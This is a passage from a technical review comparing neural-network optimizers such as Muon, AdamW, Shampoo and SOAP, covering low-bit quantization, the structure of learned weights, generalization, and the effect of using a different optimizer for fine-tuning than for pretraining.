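Shampoo degraded least at the three largest sizes, AdamW at the two smallest, and SOAP at 350 million parameters. The paper's claim that Shampoo degrades least at almost all sizes is therefore too strong. The absolute differences at 1.5 billion parameters are small, with Shampoo at 67.3%, Muon at 67.1% and AdamW at 66.8%.

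Muon lost the most accuracy at that size but still finished ahead of AdamW because it had started higher. After simple rounding, it had been almost 15 points behind AdamW. Training with the rounding evidently lets Muon's models avoid most of the damage, though the Hadamard transform may also contribute, since it spreads out large hidden units. Applying the transform to the finished models would separate the two effects.

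To compare the optimizers across sizes, the paper fits the test loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters to

$$L=\frac{A'}{(\rho N)^{\alpha}}+E,$$

where $A'$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are constants for each optimizer. The parameter efficiency $\rho$ is 1 in 16 bits and smaller in 4 bits. A 4-bit model with $N$ parameters then performs like a 16-bit model with $\rho N$. The estimates are 0.879 for Shampoo, 0.863 for AdamW, 0.856 for Scion, 0.852 for Muon, 0.822 for SOAP and 0.739 for PSGD. At 1.5 billion parameters, the difference between Shampoo and AdamW amounts to about 24 million parameters. The uncertainty of Shampoo's estimate, ±0.018, is larger than its lead over AdamW.

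Shampoo has a small advantage, but it also used more memory in training. At 1.5 billion parameters, it needed 91 GB, compared with 66 GB for AdamW and 61 GB for Muon.

At still lower precision, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-by-Bit*, tried using Muon to stabilize QAT. Their method starts from trained Llama and Mistral models and lowers the precision in stages, from 8 bits to 4 and then 2. Muon brought no consistent benefit over AdamW. It converged about as fast or slightly more slowly, ended with similar or slightly worse perplexity, and in some layers made the weights oscillate more around the rounding thresholds.

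This is weak evidence against Muon, because the experiment kept AdamW's learning-rate schedule and the paper gives no figures for the comparison. The models were also fully pretrained before the switch to Muon, so we can infer little from the result about low-bit training from scratch. Xu and colleagues suspect that at 2 bits the jumps caused by rounding dominate the gradients, leaving little useful structure for Muon to exploit.

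Their method provides further evidence that kurtosis is a poor guide to rounding damage. It splits each outlier channel into two copies that share the original weight, so it needs a rule for choosing channels. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 2-bit weights, perplexity was 24.6 without splitting, 22.4 when channels were chosen by kurtosis, and 17.1 when they were chosen by activation size multiplied by the largest weight applied to the channel. This makes sense because an error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies.

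### A distillation study and the role of chance

The supposed Muon and Adam runs in the distillation study by Sander and colleagues both turned out to use AdamW, but the study is still useful as a measure of noise. The researchers trained small adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter one. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, which chooses the rounded values to change each layer's output as little as possible on sample data.

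The runs labelled Muon lost less accuracy on six of eight benchmarks, which the first version of the paper presented as evidence of Muon's robustness. Sander and colleagues had also found a partial explanation, because activation kurtosis was lower in the models labelled Muon on four of the tasks. However, if two methods are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, one of them will win at least six of the eight about 29% of the time. The correction also reports that repeated quantizations of the same model can differ by several points.

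Differences of a few points between single quantized models are therefore unreliable. This applies to many of the smaller gaps in the six-optimizer comparison, but not to Muon's deficit of almost 15 points. Simple rounding involves no random calibration, but training runs with the same optimizer can still differ.

### Rotating a finished model

One can also remove outlier channels after training by rotating the transformer's residual stream, which does not change the function the model computes. QuaRot uses random Hadamard rotations, and SpinQuant uses rotations learned from data.

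The row (20, 1, 0.5, −0.8) shows why this works. A four-dimensional Hadamard rotation turns it into (10.35, 10.15, 10.65, 8.85). The largest entry is now about half as large, so the 4-bit step falls from 2.86 to 1.52. After rounding and rotating back, the row is (20.54, 0.76, 0.76, −0.76). The small entries are inaccurate but no longer rounded to zero, and the total squared error falls from 1.89 to 0.42. In a vector with thousands of channels, the rotation spreads an outlier much more thinly.

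Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at inference, because the rotation can be multiplied into the weights beforehand. The nonlinearity in a feed-forward block prevents this for the hidden activations, so the model has to rotate them for every token as it runs. He et al. see this extra work as a reason to prevent outliers during training, for example with SOAP.

If a model has already been trained with AdamW, rotating it takes far less compute than retraining it with a different optimizer. Rotation also reduces the benefit of a different optimizer, as the SpinQuant results for Outlier-Safe Pre-Training showed.

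Rotation has limits at very low precision. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, the rotation method SpinQuant left Llama-2 7B with a perplexity of 5,433 when weights and activations were quantized to 2 bits. Their QAT method achieved 7.7, compared with 5.5 for the original model. With so few quantization levels, even evenly spread values suffer large rounding errors, and training has to adapt the weights to these errors.

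Switching the optimizer late in training doesn't seem to remove the need for rotation either. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned the AdamW-trained SigLIP2 with Muon, large outliers remained.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

Newer hardware supports 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose levels lie closer together near zero. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, the positive levels are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each block of 16 numbers has its own scale. If the largest value in a block is 6 after scaling, only values below 0.25 become zero, so the threshold is 1/24 of the maximum instead of 1/14.

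The small blocks matter more because an outlier channel in NVFP4 affects the rounding of only the 15 other numbers in its block, whereas with one scale per row it affects the entire vector. Six outlier channels in a vector of 4,096 can affect at most 6 of its 256 blocks. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with 2-bit weights and activations, enlarging the groups that share a scale from 32 to 128 numbers raised the perplexity of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 32 to 261.

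Small blocks reduce the harm from outliers but don't eliminate it. Dong and colleagues found local spikes in their linear-attention model inside small blocks of matrices whose overall kurtosis was moderate. A measure computed over a whole matrix can therefore miss the outliers that matter for this format.

The proposed remedy, Hot-Channel Patch, relies on large channels settling into fixed positions as training proceeds. It periodically identifies these channels and adds back the part of their values that rounding removed. Together with higher precision for a few sensitive operations, it reduced the gap in training loss between NVFP4 and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

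An optimizer that prevents large channels might make such a patch unnecessary, but the NVFP4 experiments varied the architecture, not the optimizer. The benefit of such an optimizer would probably be smaller with block scales than with one scale per row, because each outlier channel reduces the precision of fewer other values. Muon's tendency to pass on more of the rounding error could then matter more, since block scales don't stop errors from growing in later layers.

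## Other differences in what the networks learn

The way large Muon-trained models pass on rounding errors suggests that an optimizer affects more than the size of a few channels. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues more generally that an optimizer influences which solution a network reaches as well as how quickly, and that researchers should use this deliberately.

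Two trained networks can also differ simply because one reached a lower loss or because the researchers tuned its learning rate more carefully.

### A regression problem with many solutions

Qu and colleagues avoid both problems by studying a case they can solve exactly. A weight matrix $W$ is trained to map one input vector $x$ to one output $y$ with the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wx-y\rVert^2$. If $x$ has more than one entry, infinitely many matrices do this perfectly, and the optimizer determines which one training finds.

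Training starts from $W=0$, and the step sizes shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, and Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum then converge to

$$W_{\text{sign}}=\frac{y\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_1},\qquad W_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ the length. Among all perfect solutions, the first has the smallest max-norm, which is the size of the largest entry. The second has the smallest spectral norm, which is the largest singular value.

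A linear model with two weights and one training example, $x=(3,1)$ and $y=1$, fits the data whenever $3w_1+w_2=1$. The gradient is always a multiple of $(3,1)$. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it moves both weights equally. Muon changes only the gradient's length, so it moves the first weight three times as far as the second.

| | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
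| Weights | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Largest entry | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Spectral norm (here the length of the row) | 0.354 | 0.316 |
| Prediction for (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction for (1, −3) | −0.5 | 0 |

The input $(1,-3)$ is perpendicular to the training example, so the data contain no information about it. Both solutions have zero loss, but they give different outputs for this input.

The disagreement depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate them so that the training input becomes $(\sqrt{10},0)$, sign descent changes only the first weight and reaches Muon's solution.

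The theorems distinguish Muon from sign descent but not from SGD. Like Muon, plain gradient descent moves along $(3,1)$ and ends at $(0.3,0.1)$. The theorems also cover only a single training example, for which the Muon and sign descent solutions both have rank one, so they can't be used to predict how the singular values of a language model's weights will differ.

### Flatter spectra in trained weights

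One way to compare those singular values is the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{srank}(W)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with 1,000 equal singular values has a stable rank of 1,000. If one of them becomes ten times as large as the others, the stable rank drops to $(100+999)/100\approx11$.

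The effective rank is less sensitive to a single large value. It uses each direction's share of the total, $q_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$:

$$\mathrm{erank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_iq_i\ln q_i\Big).$$

For the same matrix, it falls only to about 720, because the other 999 directions still hold 91% of the total. A low stable rank can therefore come from one dominant direction in an otherwise flat spectrum.

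Qu and colleagues trained two language models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. During training, the query, key and value matrices of the Muon model had a notably higher average stable rank than those of the Adam model. The comparison is fairly even because they tuned Adam's learning rate until the two models scored similarly on CORE, a collection of benchmarks (0.21 for Muon, 0.19 for Adam).

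*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in models with 160 million parameters, using effective rank and three similar measures. The measurements covered the value and output matrices of attention and the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output. Muon's spectra were flatter from the start of training and varied little across ten random seeds, while Adam's fluctuated. Muon also had a much lower loss after 10,000 steps on web text (3.57 versus 3.92), but the spectra differed too early for the lower final loss to be a likely cause.

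Flatter spectra are consistent with the suggestion that Muon-trained layers suppress less rounding error because they stretch all directions more evenly, but neither study measured rounding error.

### Rare facts

Wang and colleagues argue that flat updates help a model learn facts that seldom appear in its training data. They treat some weight matrices as associative memories, which store facts as a sum of outer products:

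$$W=\sum_i o_i\,s_i^\top.$$

Here $s_i$ represents a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and $o_i$ represents the answer. If the vectors $s_i$ are orthonormal, multiplying $s_i$ by $W$ gives the answer, $Ws_i=o_i$.

The gradient is a similar sum, in which common facts have larger coefficients. If one fact appears 100 times as often as another, gradient descent initially strengthens it about 100 times as fast. Muon's flat update strengthens both at about the same rate.

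To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers. The number of times each person appeared followed a power law, with a few people appearing very often and most only rarely. The researchers measured accuracy on the first token of each answer. For the most common people, the model soon reached almost perfect accuracy with Muon, Adam or SGD with momentum. For rare people, accuracy was lowest with SGD and clearly highest with Muon.

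They also trained only some of the matrices with Muon and the others with Adam. Muon helped with rare people mainly when it trained the attention values and outputs and the feed-forward block. The losses on web text follow the same pattern:

| Hidden matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.89 |
| Attention values and outputs | 3.76 |
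| Values, outputs and feed-forward block | 3.59 |
| All | 3.57 |

Muon helps the value and output matrices more than the query and key matrices. The number of parameters can't explain this, because both pairs have the same number. Earlier work identified the value, output and feed-forward matrices as the places where transformers store facts.

The experiment with invented people compares models over the course of training, not at equal loss. Models learn common facts first, so a model that is further along will also know more rare ones, and part of Muon's advantage may be that it learns faster. The gap of 0.36 nats on web text is also surprisingly large, given how close Qu and colleagues brought Adam to Muon by tuning Adam's learning rate. Some of the gap may come from a poor learning rate for Adam.

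The better-controlled evidence comes from a one-layer memory in which a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data. Wang and colleagues plotted the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts against the loss, so the optimizers can be compared at equal loss. The gap was much smaller with Muon than with gradient descent. With sign descent, the gap was small if the vectors representing the facts each had their own coordinates, and about as large as with gradient descent if the vectors overlapped.

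Both sets of vectors are orthonormal, so a rotation turns one into the other. Adam's lack of rotation equivariance, which allows outlier channels, can therefore also affect which facts a model learns.

A theorem makes the contrast precise for a single large step. Suppose the model gives the best-learned of $K$ facts a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. With Muon, the worst-learned fact has a probability of at least

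$$1-\epsilon\Big(1+O\Big(\frac{\log K}{K}\Big)\Big)$$

for any orthonormal vectors. With sign descent, there are orthonormal vectors for which it is only $O(\epsilon^{-0.7}K^{-0.3})$, which approaches zero as the number of facts grows.

### The preference for simple solutions

Learning strong and weak patterns at the same rate can also be a disadvantage. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start with a network of two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. Its training data contain several patterns with strengths $s_k$, which are the singular values of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. Let $\sigma_k$ be the strength of pattern $k$ in the network. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

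$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt}=2\sigma_k\,(s_k-\sigma_k).$$

Under gradient descent, each pattern initially grows exponentially at a rate of $2s_k$, where $s_k$ is the pattern's strength in the data, so the network learns strong patterns first. Under Muon without momentum, the learned strength $\sigma_k$ of every pattern instead grows as $t^2$ until it reaches $s_k$.

Suppose two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, and the network initially represents each with strength 0.001. By the time gradient descent has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weaker one. Muon finishes learning the weaker pattern when it has learned only a quarter of the stronger one. Gradient descent's tendency to pass through simple solutions before complicated ones is called simplicity bias.

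Whether this bias helps depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, adding a bright pixel whose position indicated the correct label. The pixel was a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They then tested the network on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD-trained network more often classified these images by the digit's shape, while the Muon-trained network more often classified them by the pixel. A linear classifier could read both cues from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimizer had changed how much each cue influenced the network's predictions.

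The ranking reversed when the pixel was brighter. The pixel became the stronger pattern, so simplicity bias favoured it, and Muon gave better accuracy than SGD on images without the pixel. Like Muon, Adam could do worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

Dragutinović and colleagues selected the best learning rate for each optimizer in this experiment, but they did not match the losses. Their comparison across brightness levels used each network's peak accuracy on pixel-free images, and someone who didn't know about the pixel could not choose when to stop training this way. But SGD still favored the digit's shape in a run ten times as long.

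In another experiment, seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven output modules have to produce the same four target vectors. All 49 combinations share one hidden layer, but only 14 appear in training. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fit these 14 perfectly, but only the SGD-trained network also gives correct answers for the other 35. Its hidden layer has a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires, while the Muon-trained network's hidden layer has a much higher effective rank.

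The third experiment uses a two-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks. It learns to count around a ring of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The test uses steps of −2, which never appear in training. For example, the sequence starting from 5 is 5, 3, 1, 7, 5. The transformer trained with SGD predicts these sequences almost as well as those with steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon predicts them poorly.

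Follow-up runs weaken this last result considerably:

- SGD also failed on the unseen step when the researchers added layer normalization, added feed-forward blocks, or replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.
- Adam and AdamW failed in the original setup.
- Muon still failed when each layer had only one attention head. Its tendency to train all heads at once, which Dragutinović and colleagues give as the reason for its failure, can't be the whole explanation.

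The optimizers also may not have been tuned equally, since SGD could learn the task only with a learning rate five times as high in the first layer as in the second. The counting task is therefore no reason to prefer Adam to Muon, and SGD's advantage disappeared once the transformer was more like a real language model.

### Robustness and transfer

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text, but left out SGD for these because it trains such models poorly.

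They measured robustness by testing the classifiers on images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions, and the language models on text with typing errors. They measured transfer by freezing each classifier and training a linear layer on its representations for four new tasks: recognizing satellite images, flowers, food and cars. The table gives average accuracy in percent for images and perplexity for text.

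| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| ViT-S, corrupted images | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-18, new tasks | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| ViT-S, new tasks | 74.1 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 124M, typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 354M, typing errors | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

Muon has the best average in every row, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small. Each optimizer's learning rate was tuned with the same search, and all models except the larger GPT-2 were trained with three random seeds.

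However, the models had the same training budget but different losses. A model that predicts clean text better should also predict text with typing errors better. The perplexities on text with errors, 39.7 and 37.9, differ by only 0.047 nats, so a lead of that size on clean text would fully explain the gap. Comparing models with the same clean loss would show whether Muon makes them more robust to typing errors or just better at predicting text in general.

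Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions. On one of them, Alpaca, the smaller model had a perplexity of 15.1 when pretrained with Muon and 16.3 when pretrained with Adam. On the other two sets, Muon's lead was less than one standard deviation of the Adam results. All the fine-tuning used Adam, so Muon's advantage appears to conflict with reports that a model fine-tunes best with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

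Only the theoretical part of the paper compares models at equal loss. It analyses a linear classifier whose classes form groups, as beagles and golden retrievers both belong to the dogs. Each input has a component of strength $a$ that it shares with the $n$ classes in its group, and a component of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. The ratio of the classifier's separation between groups to its separation within groups is

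$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad\rho_{\text{sign}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a=b$ and nine classes per group, this gives 3.2 for Muon and 10 for sign descent. At equal loss, the classifier trained with Muon relies less on the broad groups than the one trained with sign descent, and it has a larger margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The classifier trained with gradient descent also relies more on the groups than the one trained with Muon, except at extremely low losses.

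This agrees with Dragutinović and colleagues' account, in which Muon also gives relatively less weight to the strongest shared patterns. That helps on tests that depend on fine distinctions but hurts on tests that depend on the shared structure, such as the 35 unseen combinations.

Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the hidden representations, which averaged 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon across the layers of the smaller GPT-2. Unlike kurtosis, effective rank can help show whether Muon shrinks large directions or only turns them away from the axes. Muon seems to shrink them a little, but the ten largest directions still accounted for 83% of the total squared size of the representations, compared with 86% under Adam.

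### Does the flat spectrum matter?

Wang et al. and Ruan et al. attribute Muon's advantages to the equal singular values of its updates. Shumaylov et al. (2026), in *Muon is not that special*, argue that the equal singular values do not explain these advantages.

Some of Ruan and colleagues' own results support this objection. In ViT-S, the average effective rank of the representations was 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. SGD still did worse than Adam on corrupted images and on average across the new tasks, which suggests that more varied representations are not enough for robustness and transfer. In the larger GPT-2, Muon raised effective rank only from 28.3 to 29.7, yet its lead on text with typing errors was about 5%, as in the smaller model. In the experiment with 49 combinations, the network with the higher effective rank was the one that failed to generalize.

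This evidence is indirect because it concerns the spectra of representations and trained weights, while the dispute is about the spectrum of the updates. The strongest support for flat updates comes from the one-layer memory, where the simplified Muon changes the gradient only by equalizing its singular values. Qu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Su (2025) which suggests that the singular values should be made more equal, but perhaps not completely equal.

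Comparing Muon with Adam can't show whether flatter updates are what helps with rare facts, because the two optimizers also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would replace each singular value $\sigma$ of the momentum with $\sigma^p$, which gives SGD with momentum at $p=1$ and Muon at $p=0$. The models would be compared at equal loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each $p$. If flatness is what helps, accuracy on rare facts should rise steadily as $p$ falls.

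## Fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, such as worked mathematics problems, to make it better at one kind of task. Optimizer mismatch means fine-tuning a model with a different optimizer from the one used to pretrain it. Developers pretrained most open models with Adam, so fine-tuning one with Muon will probably create a mismatch.

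Which optimizer works best for fine-tuning a given pretrained model is a separate question from which pretraining optimizer produces models that fine-tune better. For example, Muon could be the best choice for fine-tuning Muon-pretrained models even if those models fine-tune worse than Adam-pretrained ones.

### Which optimizer should fine-tune a given model?

The developers of Moonlight, a Muon-pretrained language model with about 16 billion parameters, first reported the effect of mismatched optimizers in 2025. They pretrained a second copy with AdamW and fine-tuned early versions of both models with each optimizer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Muon-pretrained model scored 68.0% after fine-tuning with Muon and 64.9% with AdamW. The AdamW-pretrained model scored 64.6% with AdamW and 62.1% with Muon.

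Their other benchmarks support only half of this pattern. The Muon-pretrained model did best with Muon on all four tests. But the AdamW-pretrained model also did better with Muon on three of them, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (55.3% versus 52.0%). All these runs used the same learning rate, so testing several rates might have changed the ranking.

Qu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the two 561-million-parameter models whose stable ranks they had compared. They fine-tuned each model with both optimizers on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, sweeping the learning rate for each optimizer and using three random seeds. They measured relative perplexity, which is the perplexity after fine-tuning divided by the perplexity before it, so lower is better. The Muon-pretrained model reached 0.716 when fine-tuned with Muon and 0.739 with Adam. The Adam-pretrained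 model reached 0.710 with Adam and 0.719 with Muon. Switching optimizers gave worse results in both cases, but only by about 0.03 and 0.01 nats of loss.

The penalty for switching optimizers can be larger on a harder task. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. The model scored 61.7% on GSM8K when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The difference was about one point on programming, less than the standard deviation of the Adam runs, and there was no difference on commonsense questions. It is still unknown what determines the size of the penalty.

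Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at what it learned in pretraining, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A score on the new task does not measure this loss of ability. With a higher learning rate, a model usually learns more but also forgets more, so a fair comparison of optimizers has to cover many learning rates. One can plot each fine-tuned model by its loss on the new task and its loss on pretraining text. The learning–forgetting frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both losses.

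Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared such frontiers for two GPT-2 models with about 123 million parameters, one pretrained with AdamW and the other with Muon. They fine-tuned both on instructions, mathematics and code. In all six cases, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the better frontier. AdamW also did better than Muon on Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW.

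### How mismatched updates could disturb pretrained knowledge

Qu and colleagues propose that the two optimizers produce weights with different structures, as their max-norm and spectral-norm theorems suggest, and that switching optimizers for fine-tuning damages the structure left by pretraining. If so, stronger updates should do more damage.

Their learning-rate sweeps fit this explanation. Adam's best learning rate was 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model but only 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one. Muon's best rate was 0.9 on the Muon-pretrained model and 0.5 on the Adam-pretrained one. If one model were simply more fragile, both optimizers would need a lower rate on that model. Instead, each needed a lower rate on the model that the other had pretrained. (The rate of 0.9 was the highest in the sweep, so the matched Muon run might have improved further at an even higher rate.)

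Forgetting provides more direct evidence. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-7B averaged 63.5% on five commonsense benchmarks. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it averaged 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The model thus forgot more with Muon, although it also learned less mathematics. Replacing Muon's usual orthogonalization with a more accurate version lowered the average further, to 54.1%.

Qu and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning turned the weights away from their pretrained direction. On mathematics and code, the cosine distance was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large with Muon as with Adam. On the commonsense task, where Muon did as well as Adam, the distance was smaller with Muon. This is only a correlation, since the distance also depends on which learning rate worked best.

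Liu and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, which concerns activations. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss should be close to zero, so a small change to the weights affects this loss mainly through second-order terms. For a change $\Delta W$ to one weight matrix, they approximate the forgetting as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\Delta W)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert_2^2,$$

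where $x$ is the matrix's input when the model processes pretraining text. A change does little harm if it hardly affects the matrix's output on that text.

Suppose that the weight matrix is $n\times n$ and that a Muon step and a sign-descent step have the same Frobenius norm, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F=\sqrt n$. An exact Muon step is then an orthogonal matrix, which changes the output by $\lVert x\rVert_2$ for every input $x$. The sign-descent step can change it by as much as $\lVert x\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute entries. For a Gaussian input with 1,000 coordinates, this maximum is about 25 times the change from Muon. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the two are equal. Sparse inputs, with most coordinates near zero, therefore limit how much sign descent, and presumably Adam, can change the output.

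Liu and colleagues found that the inputs to linear layers are sparser in AdamW-trained models than in Muon-trained ones. They propose that AdamW pretraining produces activations that make later AdamW updates less harmful, while Muon's updates suit the denser activations of a Muon-pretrained model. They prove that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gives close to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. The proof assumes that the activations already have the form associated with the pretraining optimizer, so it shows that the explanation is consistent, but the experiments don't establish that sparsity causes the mismatch effect.

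### What low-rank adapters change

If strong updates cause the damage, restricting them should help. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common fine-tuning method that does this. It freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With rank $r=8$, as in most of Qu and colleagues' experiments, a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix has about 25,000 trainable parameters instead of 2.4 million. The optimizer acts on $A$ and $B$ separately, so Muon orthogonalizes the update to each thin matrix and leaves $W_0$ unchanged.

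The table gives relative perplexity for the two small models and GSM8K accuracy for Llama 2-7B.

| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained, perplexity | Adam-pretrained, perplexity | Llama 2-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 | 57.4 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 | 61.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 | 59.6 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 | 59.6 |

LoRA shrinks the gap between the optimizers from 0.023 to 0.014 (39%) after Muon pretraining, and from 0.009 to 0.002 (78%) after Adam pretraining. The larger reduction is less impressive because LoRA worsened both optimizers' results on the Adam-pretrained model, Adam's more than Muon's. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA improved the results of Adam, the mismatched optimizer. On Llama 2-7B, LoRA raised Muon's accuracy by about two points and lowered Adam's by about two.

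LoRA therefore makes the choice of optimizer matter less, but in all three comparisons, fine-tuning all the weights with the matched optimizer still gave the best result. On programming, using LoRA instead of fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 27.9% with Adam and from 34.4% to 29.5% with Muon.

A higher rank allows larger changes to the weights, so the penalty for mismatched optimizers should return as the rank grows. This happened when Llama 2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics. Muon did at least as well as Adam at low and moderate ranks, but at high ranks its accuracy fell while Adam's kept rising. Forgetting with Muon first decreased as the rank grew, and it increased quickly only above a rank of about 64. Qu and colleagues suggest that very low-rank adapters cause more forgetting because they have too little room to learn the task without disturbing other knowledge.

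Liu and colleagues question whether LoRA protects pretrained knowledge better than full fine-tuning. For every LoRA model in their GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned model that forgot less and learned at least as much. Earlier research had concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but it had compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for learning. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning also reduces forgetting, and it reduces learning less than LoRA does.

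These results don't contradict those of Qu and colleagues, because the GPT-2 comparison used the matched optimizer for both methods. LoRA can reduce the damage from a mismatch and still be worse than avoiding the mismatch. If a model was pretrained with Adam and there is enough memory, fine-tuning it with Adam is the simpler remedy.

### Which pretraining optimizer leaves a better starting point?

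The fine-tuning advantage that Ruan and colleagues found for Muon-pretrained models may depend on how long the models trained. Li, Gai and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 30 to 600 million parameters and trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text, which gave ratios of 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter. A ratio of about 20 makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

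For each model size and amount of data, the AdamW-pretrained and Muon-pretrained models with the lowest pretraining loss were fine-tuned on four datasets over a wide range of learning rates. Their learning–forgetting frontiers were then compared. The crossover is the smallest amount of data at which AdamW's frontier is better on average.

Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every model size and with every amount of data. It also had the better frontier when pretrained on little data, but the worse one when pretrained on enough data. The table lists the crossover points in tokens per parameter.

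| Parameters | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60M | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100M | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300M | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600M | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

On StackMathQA, AdamW overtakes Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models but at 10 in the largest. In the 600-million-parameter models, AdamW overtakes Muon on all four datasets by 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio. If this pattern continued in larger models, AdamW would overtake Muon in most models that people use, but the experiments don't go beyond 600 million parameters.

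Li and colleagues describe this as a crossover at progressively smaller data budgets, which is true when data is measured in tokens per parameter, but the trend mostly disappears in total tokens. On StackMathQA, the crossover comes at 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest models, between 4 and 6 billion for the middle sizes, and at 6 billion for the largest. On Alpaca, it rises from 4.8 to 12 billion. These figures are rough because each amount of data tested was twice the previous one, but they suggest that total tokens may matter more than tokens per parameter.

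Li and colleagues point to two changes that favour AdamW as models grow. In models trained on 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinks with model size. Muon-pretrained models also forget more than AdamW-pretrained ones at the same loss on the new task, and this gap widens with model size.

The reversal remained when Li and colleagues chose the pretraining learning rate that gave the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. It also remained when they mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, although this moved the crossover for the 60-million-parameter models on StackMathQA from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. Penalizing changes to weights that matter for the pretraining loss gave a similar result, except that Muon moved ahead again on StackMathQA at the largest amount of data.

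The GPT-2 experiments by Liu and colleagues fit these crossovers surprisingly well. They trained their models on about 65 tokens per parameter. For models of 100 million parameters, this is below the crossover on Alpaca and above the crossovers on mathematics. When they used the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning, Muon was clearly better on Alpaca and slightly worse on mathematics, even though the model pretrained with Muon started with a much lower loss on both.

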